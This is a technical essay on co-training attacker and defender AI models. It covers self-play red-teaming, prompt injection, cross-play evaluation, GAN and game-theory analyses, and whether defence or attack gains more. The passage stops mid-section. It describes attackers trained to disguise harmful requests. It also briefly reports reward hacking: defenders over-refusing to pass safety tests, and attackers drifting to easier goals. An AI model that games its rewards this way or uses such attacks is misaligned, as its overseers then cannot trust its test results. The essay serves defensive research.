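# Whether Training Attackers and Defenders Against Each Other Helps Both Equally

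## What co-training is and how to tell who gained

Developers who want an AI system to withstand attack often build a second AI system to attack it. In co-training, both systems keep learning, each from the other's current behaviour. An attacker targeting a chatbot writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer. Against an agent, a language model that can read email, browse or run code for its user, the attacker may use prompt injection, which means planting text in what the model reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In software security, the attacker looks for flaws in programs, for instance by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it misbehave. It can show that a flaw is real with a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw. A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds and repairs flaws without human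 help, and in some contests also exploits them.

A developer who co-trains usually means to release only the defender. But the process also produces a better attacker, and other people can train attackers the same way. So it matters whether the two roles improve equally, and answering that requires first deciding what counts as improvement.

### The training loop

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop for chatbots that has most of the usual parts. Each round starts from a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to be stealthier, or a harmless one to look suspicious while staying harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A third model, the judge, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the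 answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. Based on these labels, the defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender gets one of these wrong. A reinforcement-learning step then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, to make rewarded behavior more likely, so both the attacker and the defender are slightly different in the next round.

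Here one model plays both roles. This is self-play, a form of co-training in which a model trains against copies or relatives of itself. Other designs use separate weights for the attacker and defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes one that alternates between the two, freezing one model for a number of steps while the other trains.

Apart from some small bonuses, Liu and colleagues' game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) similarly pit a generator that makes fakes against a discriminator that tries to spot them. Theorists usually ask whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and whether training reaches it.

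Many security games are not zero-sum. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained agents against prompt injection and gave the defender a reward of 1 for finishing the user's task uncompromised, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 for falling for the attack. A defender can therefore lose reward even when no attack succeeds. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, the two rewards always cancel, so a plot of training rewards cannot show both sides improving, even when both are.

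### Fixed opponents and learning ones

Adversarial training is the broader term. It covers any training on inputs chosen to make the model fail, whether or not the attacker that finds them learns anything. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers as a min-max problem, which in simplified notation is:

$$\min_{w}\;\operatorname*{avg}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{d\in S}\; L(w,\, x+d,\, y)$$

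The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input, such as an image, is $x$, and its correct label is $y$. The attacker's change to the input is $d$, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as shifting each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. The loss, $L$, depends on the model's weights, $w$, and grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that produces the highest loss. "Avg" averages that loss over the images and labels the model is meant to handle. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the weights that make the average worst-case loss as low as possible.

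Mądry and colleagues approximated the attack by repeatedly nudging each image in the direction that raises the loss, then took an ordinary training step on the result. This attacker responds to the defender because it searches against the current weights, but it keeps nothing from one image to the next, so after a million images it searches no better than it did at the start. It falls between a stored collection of attacks, which stays the same whatever the defender does, and a learning attacker, which carries over what worked and is the only one of the three that makes the training co-training.

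Liu and colleagues' objective has the same form with the signs reversed, so the attacker minimises a safety score that the defender maximises. But the formula assumes that the attacker finds the true worst case, and a trained attacker finds only what it has learned to find. A defender can therefore score very well because its attacker is weak.

A model also learns differently when its opponent is learning too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, a single tactic came to account for 86.3% of its attacks. This narrowing onto a few outputs or strategies that work against the current opponent is called mode collapse. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. They also compared two ways of training a defender, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model: self-play and training on a stored set of attacks. On the adversarial prompts of WildGuardTest, a public test set, the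 defender's rate of harmful answers fell from 16.9% before training to 9.4% with stored attacks and 5.4% with self-play.

### Three meanings of "gain"

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal. Studies define it very differently. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, counted only examples that the model had handled correctly before the attack. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, gave the attacker five attempts at each scenario in their main test and counted a success if any attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of working, the success rate under that rule would be 67%.

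"The attacker gained" can mean three things. The attacker may get better results against its current training partner, which can be measured during training without extra tests. It may do better against an opponent that stays the same while the attacker learns. Or it may become more useful outside the training game, on targets and tasks that neither side encountered in training.

A defender can improve much more on the application used in training than on new ones. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained attackers to hide known kinds of weakness in software changes, and defenders to catch them in review. They scored the defender by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes it caught and the share of clean changes it passed, so guessing scores 50%. On the application used in training, the score rose from 61.4% for the untrained model to 87.0%. On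 four applications the defender had never seen, it rose from 55.9% to 64.8%, a gain about a third as large.

Results against the current partner are the least informative of the three, because both sides are changing. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Simione and Nolfi (2019) encountered it with simulated predator and prey robots in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. They point out that a flat score may mean that both populations have stalled, or that both are improving at the same pace. A rising score is also ambiguous, because the opponent may have got worse.

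The two sides can also go round in circles. Suppose the predators' strategy A beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A. The predators switch to D, which beats C. If B happens to beat D, the prey go back to B, and the predators go back to A. Each switch was an improvement against the current opponent, but after four of them neither side is any better than before. Simione and Nolfi call improvement against the current opponent local progress. They distinguish it from historical progress, which is against past opponents, and global progress, which is against all possible ones.

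A learner's own training metric can similarly mislead. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports a defender that scored a perfect 1.00 on its training measure in the last rounds of co-training. This measure checks whether the defender prefers the approved answer to the rejected one more strongly than the original model did. Yet 57 to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded over the final iterations, which the metric alone would not have revealed. The defender had only about 12 optimisation steps per update, so longer training might have closed the gap between its score and its resistance to attacks.

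### A worked example

The remedy is cross-play, which means saving copies of both sides during training and then testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. The table below uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Training produced attackers A0, A1 and A2 and defenders D0, D1 and D2, in that order, and each cell gives an attack success rate.

| Invented data | D0 | D1 | D2 |
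|---|---|---|---|
| **A0** | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| **A1** | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **A2** | 75% | 60% | 40% |

Attackers and defenders both improve, but the training run shows only the diagonal, where each attacker meets the defender of its own generation and the result stays at 40%. Each new attacker does better than the last against the same defender (down any column), and each new defender does better than the last against the same attacker (along any row).

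To tell who gained more, we can test each side against the other's first version. Against D0, the attacker's success rate rose from 40% to 75%, a gain of 35 percentage points. Against A0, the defender cut attack success from 40% to 10%, a gain of 30 points. The attacker seems to have gained more.

Instead of using percentage points, researchers often convert a success rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before comparing or fitting anything, as *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) does. Chess Elo ratings are also log-odds in a different unit, with 400 points representing odds of 10 to 1, as *ArtifactArena* (2026) explains. Raising the attacker's success rate from 40% to 75% multiplies its odds of success by 4.5, a gain of 1.50 in log-odds. The defender lowers the attacker's success rate from 40% to 10%, which divides the odds by 6, a gain of 1.79, so the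 defender gains more on this scale even though the attacker gains more in percentage points.

The choice of yardstick matters just as much:

| Opponent held fixed | Attacker's gain, A0 to A2 | Defender's gain, D0 to D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other side's first version | 35 points (1.50 log-odds) | 30 points (1.79) |
| Other side's middle version | 40 points (1.79) | 40 points (1.79) |
| Other side's last version | 30 points (1.79) | 35 points (1.50) |

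Against the last versions, the answer to who gained more reverses on both scales, and averaged over all three opponents, the two sides tie exactly. The same nine numbers can support the claim that the attacker gained more, that the defender gained more, or that they gained equally. A claim that co-training helps both sides equally means little without the scale and the opponent used to measure the gains.

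The better scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. If harm is proportional to the number of attacks that succeed, percentage points track it directly. If an attacker can try again, percentage points understate the defender's gains at low success rates: cutting success from 10% to 1% is only 9 points, but it raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 100. Log-odds capture that improvement, but they would count zero successes as an infinite gain. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* avoids this by treating zero successes in $N$ trials as half a success. Under that rule, part of the measured gain for very strong defenders depends on the size of the test: a defender that starts at 10% and then stops every attack gains 2.4 if the tester made 50 attempts and 4.7 if the tester made 500.

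Real cross-play tables have some of the same features. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's success rate against the current defender stayed near 14% over 1,000 training steps. Against the defenders' frozen first versions it rose from 19% to 37%, while the defender's balanced accuracy against the attackers' first versions rose from 62% to 89%. These gains of 18 and 27 points are in different units, so they shouldn't be compared. Their full table puts both roles on one scale, where the effect of changing the attacker spans 33 points and the effect of changing the defender spans 31. With 120 attempts in each cell, the two effects are effectively equal. But the attack success rates are low, which leaves the attacker more room to improve. A defender that starts out letting 19% of attacks through can gain at most 19 points, while the attacker can gain up to 81.

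Man and colleagues' table is messier. Their two sides learn by rewriting libraries of written advice while the model weights stay fixed. Averaged over all attackers, success fell from 51.0% against the first guardrail to 32.7% against the second revision, and two more revisions brought no further improvement. Each new attacker gained between 1.6 and 4.7 points on the guardrail it had just faced, where a single test case is worth about 1.5. And no attacker was best against everyone: the third was strongest against the three earliest guardrails, the second and fourth against later ones. When that happens, a single "strength" score for each side leaves out part of the story. (OpenAI's results for its attacker GPT-Red came out tidier, with later versions better against nearly every saved defender, according to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*.)

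### What a fair test needs

Cross-play within one training run doesn't show how well an attacker or defender handles unfamiliar opponents, since all the opponents trained together. Man and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own table, which they computed on the training tasks. A fair test needs held-out opponents, meaning attackers and defenders that took no part in the training. Simione and Nolfi built this idea into the training. From populations of 80, they evolved 10 robots at a time against 10 opponents and then ranked the results against all 80, which removed any robot that had improved only against its training opponents. Keeping an archive of old opponents is less reliable. In earlier experiments that they cite, it produced robots that did well against the archive but performed worse than robots evolved without one.

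Both the attacker and the defender need a held-out test, but studies focused mainly on the defender tend to skip the attacker's. Pahwa and colleagues ran both tests when they applied their method to chatbot jailbreaks, and found that what each side learned carried over to opponents it hadn't trained against. Their trained filter cut attack success on WildGuardTest from 36.0% with no filter to 4.6%. Their attacker's success against WildGuard, a released filter from another team, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%.

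A fair comparison must also match total compute, including what co-training uses to run the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44 to 48% longer than training on stored attacks, so comparing the two at equal numbers of steps favours self-play. When both methods included an extra supervised phase, their total times were about equal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It counts all the compute used for defence, including the search for attacks to train on, until attack success falls to 10% and stays there at the next check. It also requires ordinary accuracy to remain within 2 points of its starting level. Howe and colleagues measured how much more compute an attacker needs to keep its success rate when the defender doubles its own. The attacker needed less than double at every model size they studied, which favours the attacker, though the advantage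 shrank as models grew.

Each role can also earn reward without doing its assigned task. An attacker, for example, can switch to an easier goal. In Liu and colleagues' frozen-defender runs, the share of rewritten prompts that kept their original intent dropped to about 60%. Pahwa and colleagues guarded against this by rewarding the attacker only if its code change built, passed the tests and contained a weakness that a real exploit could trigger.

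A defender can game safety tests by over-refusing, which means rejecting harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Testers often measure this with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training a small Qwen model to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe responses across several tests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. Liu and colleagues tested a rival defence that almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but cut the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. In a cross-play table, a defender like that would show near-zero attack success against every attacker and look like the winner on any scale. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by also reporting how often the agent finished its task and stayed safe, a measure on which a defender that refused everything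 would score zero. Against adaptive attackers, their full method, co-training followed by a round of supervised examples, cut attack success from 41.3% to 0.2% and raised safe completion from 39.6% to 76.2%.

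## What game theory and GANs predict about the two roles

If co-training settles at a Nash equilibrium, the payoffs there show which role the game favours. In a GAN, the most studied example, the generator is the attacker (the forger) and the discriminator is the defender (the detector), and the equilibrium favours the generator.

### The forger's equilibrium

The discriminator, $D$, looks at an image $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. In the original version of the game, from 2014, which Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) analyse in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, the discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

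$$L = \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{real } x}\, \log D(x) \;+\; \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{fake } x}\, \log\big(1 - D(x)\big)$$

Neither term can rise above zero, and $L$ reaches zero only if the discriminator gives every real image a 1 and every fake a 0.

To find the best discriminator, hold the generator still and consider one image at a time. Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for how common the image is among real images and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ for how common it is among fakes. The image contributes $p_{\text{data}} \log D + p_{\text{gen}} \log(1-D)$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}/D = p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, and therefore

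$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

An image that is three times as common among real images as among fakes should score 0.75.

The generator then tries to minimize $L$, which equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD} - 2\log 2$ when the detector is $D^*$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart $p_{\text{gen}}$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ are. It is 0 when they are identical and $\log 2$ when they don't overlap. So $L$ ranges from 0, when no fake could pass for real, down to about −1.39, when the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. A generator flexible enough to reach that minimum wins, because $p_{\text{gen}} = p_{\text{data}}$ for every image, so $D^*$ is one half everywhere and the detector does no better than chance.

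The detector hasn't learned badly, since no detector can do better than chance against perfect fakes. But if it outputs one half for every image, it would also fail to catch the crude fakes from the start of training, and a cross-play table would show no gain against any generator, old or new. GAN developers can accept this because they usually want the generator, but a developer who co-trains for security wants to release the detector.

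### A defender with a safe move

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very different game, a version of chatbot safety based on Liu and colleagues' self-play. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns 0 or more, and a refusal earns exactly 0 whatever the prompt. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

At equilibrium, this defender averages a reward of at least 0 on every prompt. If one prompt gave it a negative average, the attacker would send only that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing, which guarantees it 0. So if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, all its replies at equilibrium are safe, although a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium.

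GANs and attacker-defender training are both zero-sum games between two learners, but a GAN's discriminator ends up guessing, while the defender ends up unbeatable. The outcomes differ because the defender can refuse, whereas the discriminator has no answer that is safe for every image.

How much that move helps depends on its price, as an invented game shows. Suppose the attacker can disguise a harmful request so well that it looks identical to a harmless one. In each round it sends one kind or the other, and the defender answers or refuses. Answering a harmful request costs the defender 1, refusing a harmless one costs $c$, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the defender answers with probability $a$, harmful requests cost it $a$ on average and harmless ones cost it $c(1-a)$. The attacker will send whichever kind costs more, so the defender does best by making the two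 equal:

$$a = \frac{c}{1+c}, \qquad \text{average loss} = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When refusals carry no penalty ($c = 0$), the defender loses nothing, as in La Malfa and colleagues' game. When a wrong refusal is penalized as much as a wrong answer ($c = 1$), the defender loses one half per round, the same result as a GAN discriminator guessing at chance. At $c = 0.1$ it loses about 0.09. These figures assume that harmful requests are perfectly disguised, which is a strong assumption, and a defender that can partly tell the requests apart will lose less. Competition is equally fierce at every value of $c$, so the differences in the defender's losses come only from the payoffs.

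A developer chooses those payoffs, and Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against making them exact opposites. If the attacker wins whenever the defender's reply is bad, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They argue that this is too easy and that the resulting defender won't be robust. Instead, they reward the attacker when a harmful request gets a helpful answer or a harmless one gets deflected.

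Penalising both models for drifting from their starting points leaves a single equilibrium in an idealised setting, where training can adjust the replies to each prompt independently. But the penalty also keeps the defender from ever becoming perfectly safe, because any reply the starting model might have given keeps some probability, however small.

### Why training can circle the equilibrium

Training may never reach the equilibrium. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show this with a simple game, $V = xy$. If $V$ is the damage done, the defender picks $x$ to lower it and the attacker picks $y$ to raise it. Both numbers can be positive or negative. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, where neither side can change the damage by moving alone.

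Let both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + 0.1x$$

Squaring both and adding them gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium. The cross terms, $-0.2xy$ and $+0.2xy$, cancel, leaving

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

The squared distance grows by 1% with each step, so after 100 steps the players are $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral but can't reverse it, since a step of size $\eta$ always multiplies the squared distance by $1 + \eta^2$.

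The two sides also take turns appearing to win. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the damage is 0.54 after 8 steps, which favours the attacker, and −0.63 after 24 steps, which favours the defender. A full circle takes about 63 steps. If someone stopped the run early and compared scores, the result would mostly depend on when they stopped.

GAN developers widely let the two sides take turns to update, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). In the example, the attacker's step then uses the defender's new position: $y_{\text{new}} = y + 0.1x_{\text{new}}$. This small change stops the spiral. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found a quantity that alternating updates leave unchanged, which here is

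$$x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$$

The size of $xy$ is at most half of $x^2 + y^2$, so the last term adds or subtracts at most 5% of that sum. Because the total can't change, the distance from the equilibrium barely changes either. Players who start at distance 1 stay between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever, circling the equilibrium on an ellipse without ever reaching it.

One way to get them there is to look ahead. Gidel and colleagues had each side calculate where both players would be after an ordinary step, then move using the gradient from that point. In the same game, this shrinks the distance to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. When they applied look-ahead and averaging methods to a GAN trained on small photographs, two standard image-quality scores improved by 4 to 6%, a small gain compared with the change in the toy game.

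When the players alternate updates, they circle zero, so the average of all their positions approaches zero at a rate proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. With simultaneous updates, even the average diverges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends the $1/t$ rate to games in which each side chooses probabilities over a fixed list of moves. In these games, getting 100 times closer to equilibrium takes about 100 times as many steps with alternating updates, compared with 10,000 times as many under the known $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate for simultaneous ones. The full guarantee requires an equilibrium in which both sides use every available move at least sometimes. Otherwise it holds only near the equilibrium. Security games probably lack such an equilibrium, since a sensible attacker wouldn't use an attack that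 never works.

The duality gap measures how far the attacker and defender are from equilibrium by adding up how much each could still gain if it switched to its best reply. A small gap means neither has much left to gain, but a large one doesn't show which role is lagging, because it is a sum.

Neural networks are harder to analyse than lists of probabilities. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved what they believe is the first guarantee that two competing neural networks, each with two layers, will reach a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee holds with high probability when the networks start from random weights and take turns updating. But the loss, as a function of the networks' outputs, has to be bowl-shaped for one player and dome-shaped for the other. The networks also have to be extremely wide, because the required width grows with the cube of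 the number of training examples, so doubling the data means eight times the width. The theorem shows that training two neural networks against each other doesn't have to lead to cycling, but it doesn't cover anything like a language model.

### When one side stops learning

A GAN can also fail in the opposite direction from its equilibrium, with the detector winning outright. Real images fill only a thin sliver of all possible combinations of pixels. Fakes fill another thin sliver, and the two barely overlap even when the fakes look good. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, and that it is flat around almost every image, meaning that a slight change to a fake doesn't change its score. The generator has nothing else to learn from. If the discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of this perfect one, the size of the generator's gradient is below

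$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its weights. Bringing the discriminator ten times closer to perfect, from $\epsilon = 0.01$ to $0.001$, cuts the limit about tenfold.

This happens in practice too. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly went to zero, even against the 25-pass generator, whose fakes were remarkably good. It sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

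Both roles suffer when the discriminator wins decisively, because the generator stops improving and the discriminator never trains on better fakes. A language-model attacker can also stall if every attempt fails and earns the same reward, since reinforcement learning then can't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

As a partial fix, the inventors of GANs suggested that the generator maximise $\log D$ on its fakes instead of minimising $\log(1-D)$. For a fake that scores 0.01, the new objective is about 100 times as steep. The change also makes the game non-zero-sum, but leaves the points where both sides stop moving unchanged. According to *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of such methods, it eases the problem without fully solving it and makes training less stable.

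Developers can also give the two sides separate learning rates, which can correct an imbalance but doesn't stop the circling. In the $xy$ game with simultaneous steps, rates of 0.2 and 0.05 produce the same 1% growth as two rates of 0.1, because only the product of the rates matters when each side's distance is measured relative to its own rate. Which side should be faster depends on what the losing side can still learn. Mądry and colleagues' attacker runs a whole search before each defender step, so it is in effect a very fast learner. This helps their defender, because an image that fools it produces a steep loss to descend. In a GAN, however, a very fast discriminator leaves the generator with a flat loss, which gives it little to learn from.

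Mode collapse comes from treating the opponent as fixed. Against a frozen discriminator, a generator's result is the weighted average of its images' scores, which is highest when all the weight is on the best-scoring image. The ideal generator would therefore produce that image over and over. The full GAN objective discourages this because a discriminator that can respond would soon mark that image as fake. An attacker facing a frozen defender has the same incentive to repeat its best attack, which fits the mode collapse in Liu and colleagues' frozen-defender run.

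Training with only one attack tactic is worse for the defender than for the attacker. The attacker may need only one tactic that works, but the defender gets no practice against the others.

When the attacker changes tactics, the defender may forget how to stop the old ones. Its updates depend only on the attacks it currently faces, so a new update can undo an old defence, and the attacker can return to a tactic that had stopped working. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured a related weakness in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by comparing how agents performed with the partners they had trained with and with partners from separate runs. The agents had overfitted to their own partners, and more so when they could see less of their surroundings. That is worrying for security, where each side often sees little of the other beyond its messages.

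### Training against the past

The oldest remedy for circling and forgetting is to train against the opponent's whole history. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, each player assumes the opponent will pick at random from all its past moves, and plays the best reply. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any zero-sum game, the frequencies of the two players' past moves converge to an equilibrium.

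However, the players' current behaviour may not converge. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a rock-paper-scissors example in which both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each streak two rounds longer than the last. After 900 rounds, each has played 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, close to the ideal third of each. But the last 59 rounds were all scissors, so anyone facing the current player could win every time with rock. If a developer trained a defender this way and released the latest version, it would be very easy to beat, while a random mix of all the saved versions would be close to unbeatable.

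Running a random mix of large models is awkward, so developers sometimes average the models' weights instead. Paulus and colleagues generate training examples from a moving average of each model's weights, which shifts slightly toward the newest weights at each update. Each side's opponent therefore changes more gradually, but a model with averaged weights doesn't necessarily behave like a random mix of the models that were averaged.

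Learning from an opponent's past moves can also be very slow. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the duality gap in fictitious play shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a game of ten moves per player in which halving the gap takes eight times as many. In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that convergence can be much slower. For every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ moves per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. When $k$ is 8, each player has 76 moves and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

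These games were designed to converge slowly, and real contests between attackers and defenders may converge much faster. But a developer who runs only a few rounds can't count on reaching the convergence that Robinson's theorem guarantees in the long run. In games that aren't zero-sum, including many security games, play may never converge. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) traces the first known example of this failure to a three-by-three game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964.

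Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, even the feeble early ones. Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles, lets the developer choose the weights. It keeps a set of saved strategies for each role and plays them against each other to fill in a payoff table, much like a cross-play table. From the table it calculates how often each saved opponent should appear. It then trains a new strategy for each role against opponents drawn in those proportions, adds the new strategies to the sets and repeats. Several older methods turn out to be special cases:

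| Opponents in the next round | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest | Iterated best response | Can cycle and forget |
| All past versions equally | Fictitious play | Spends time on weak opponents |
| An equilibrium mix of saved versions | Double oracle | Ignores opponents outside that mix |

Lanctot and colleagues compromised by guaranteeing every saved opponent a small minimum share of the training games. Their method requires extra training and testing. With 50 saved strategies for each of the two roles, the full table has 2,500 pairings.

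DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a league of this kind. Its main agents trained against themselves and frozen earlier versions, playing more often against the opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, were there mainly to find weaknesses in the main agents so that the main agents could improve. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players.

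Designers can therefore choose to give one side of a league more varied opponents than the other. Old attackers help a defender keep its old defences, while training against varied defenders pushes an attacker towards tactics that work on many targets, which was OpenAI's aim when it trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders. Such training makes the attacker a better tester, but also more dangerous if its developers lose control of it. Simione and Nolfi cite robot experiments showing that a large archive of past opponents does not guarantee broad skill.

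## Why defending can be harder than attacking, and when it is not

Even if a league trained both sides equally well, an attacker would need only one input that works, while a defender would have to handle every input it might receive. Security researchers have long disputed whether this gives attackers a lasting advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that the field has too many facets for a single answer. But several of the arguments depend on conditions precise enough to test.

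### One failure is enough

Suppose a defender stops 99% of attempts, and attempts are independent. An attacker with 300 tries has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To cut that chance to 5%, the defender would have to stop about 99.98% of attempts, which means making roughly 60 times fewer mistakes.

However, a single attack often has to get past several defences. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs": the attacker needs only one path to work, but a path works only if every step along it does. With $n$ independent paths of $k$ steps, and a probability $s$ of passing each step, the chance of a breach is

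$$1-(1-s^k)^n$$

If each path has five steps and the attacker passes each step with probability one half, a single path works 3% of the time, and 20 paths give the attacker a 47% chance. Adding another such step to every path doubles the number of paths the attacker needs for the same odds, so adding three raises the number from 20 to about 160.

That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, and sometimes they don't. Lohn points out that the Heartbleed flaw let attackers read other people's private data with few other defences to stop them. AI systems also tend to share weaknesses, so two AI filters may fail together.

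Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that each step of an attack is another chance for detection. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models this for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to an organisation's staff. In its baseline, each message has a 3% chance of fooling its recipient and about a 2.5% chance of being reported, and a single report exposes the whole campaign. An attacker who sends 100 messages has a 95% chance of fooling someone, but only an 8% chance of doing so without being reported. The chance of fooling someone without being reported peaks at 28%, with 26 messages.

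In the same model, improvements on both sides can cancel out. If AI makes the messages as convincing as individually tailored ones, the attacker's best chance rises to 84%. If automated detection also improves, from catching 1% of messages to 25%, that chance falls back to 28%. Lohn and Jackson warn that 25% may be optimistic. Detection also does not protect a defender whose opponent can practise on a private copy, because nobody is watching for failed attempts there.

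### Who moves second

One guard has to protect a building with two doors. If the guard has to choose a door first and a burglar can see the choice, the burglar always gets in. If the burglar has to commit first, the guard always stops the break-in. If the guard secretly flips a coin, the burglar gets in half the time, even if the burglar knows about the coin. Randomness therefore removes the advantage of moving second, but only when the burglar gets one try, because a burglar who can try both doors gets in anyway.

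*Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem for defenders with a limited repair budget. Both sides can see public scores for how dangerous each flaw is, so an attacker can work out the defender's best plan and attack whatever it leaves unrepaired. Each side can anticipate the other's choice and adjust, and their best replies eventually cycle. The solution is again a random mix of plans.

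A released AI model is usually in the position of the guard who chose first, because its developer fixes the weights and attackers then search for whatever still works. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two sets of tests in which attackers adapted to the defence they faced. They got past 12 defences in one set and all eight in the other. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection once the attacker adapts, and recommends searching for new attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did.

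Co-training gives a defender practice against an opponent that adapts. In a related argument about software, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, because current defensive tools look for flaws but are poor at predicting how attacks will occur. It proposes that defenders build their own attacking agents and use them to learn which flaws an attacker would probably exploit.

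The order of moves can also change after release. A developer who sees a new attack and updates the model moves second, at least until the attacker adapts again.

### More data for the same task

A defender may also need more training data than an ordinary learner. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model in which each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and $d$ measurements, such as the pixels of an image:

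$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here $\theta$ is the pattern that separates the classes, with entries of typical size 1, and $z$ is random noise. The noise level, $\sigma$, is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. In a large image, the class is then hard to tell from a single pixel but easy to tell from all the pixels together. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier that, with high probability, gets at most 1% of new images wrong. Multiplying the example by its label gives a template, $w = yx$, and the classifier labels each new image by the sign of $w\cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries.

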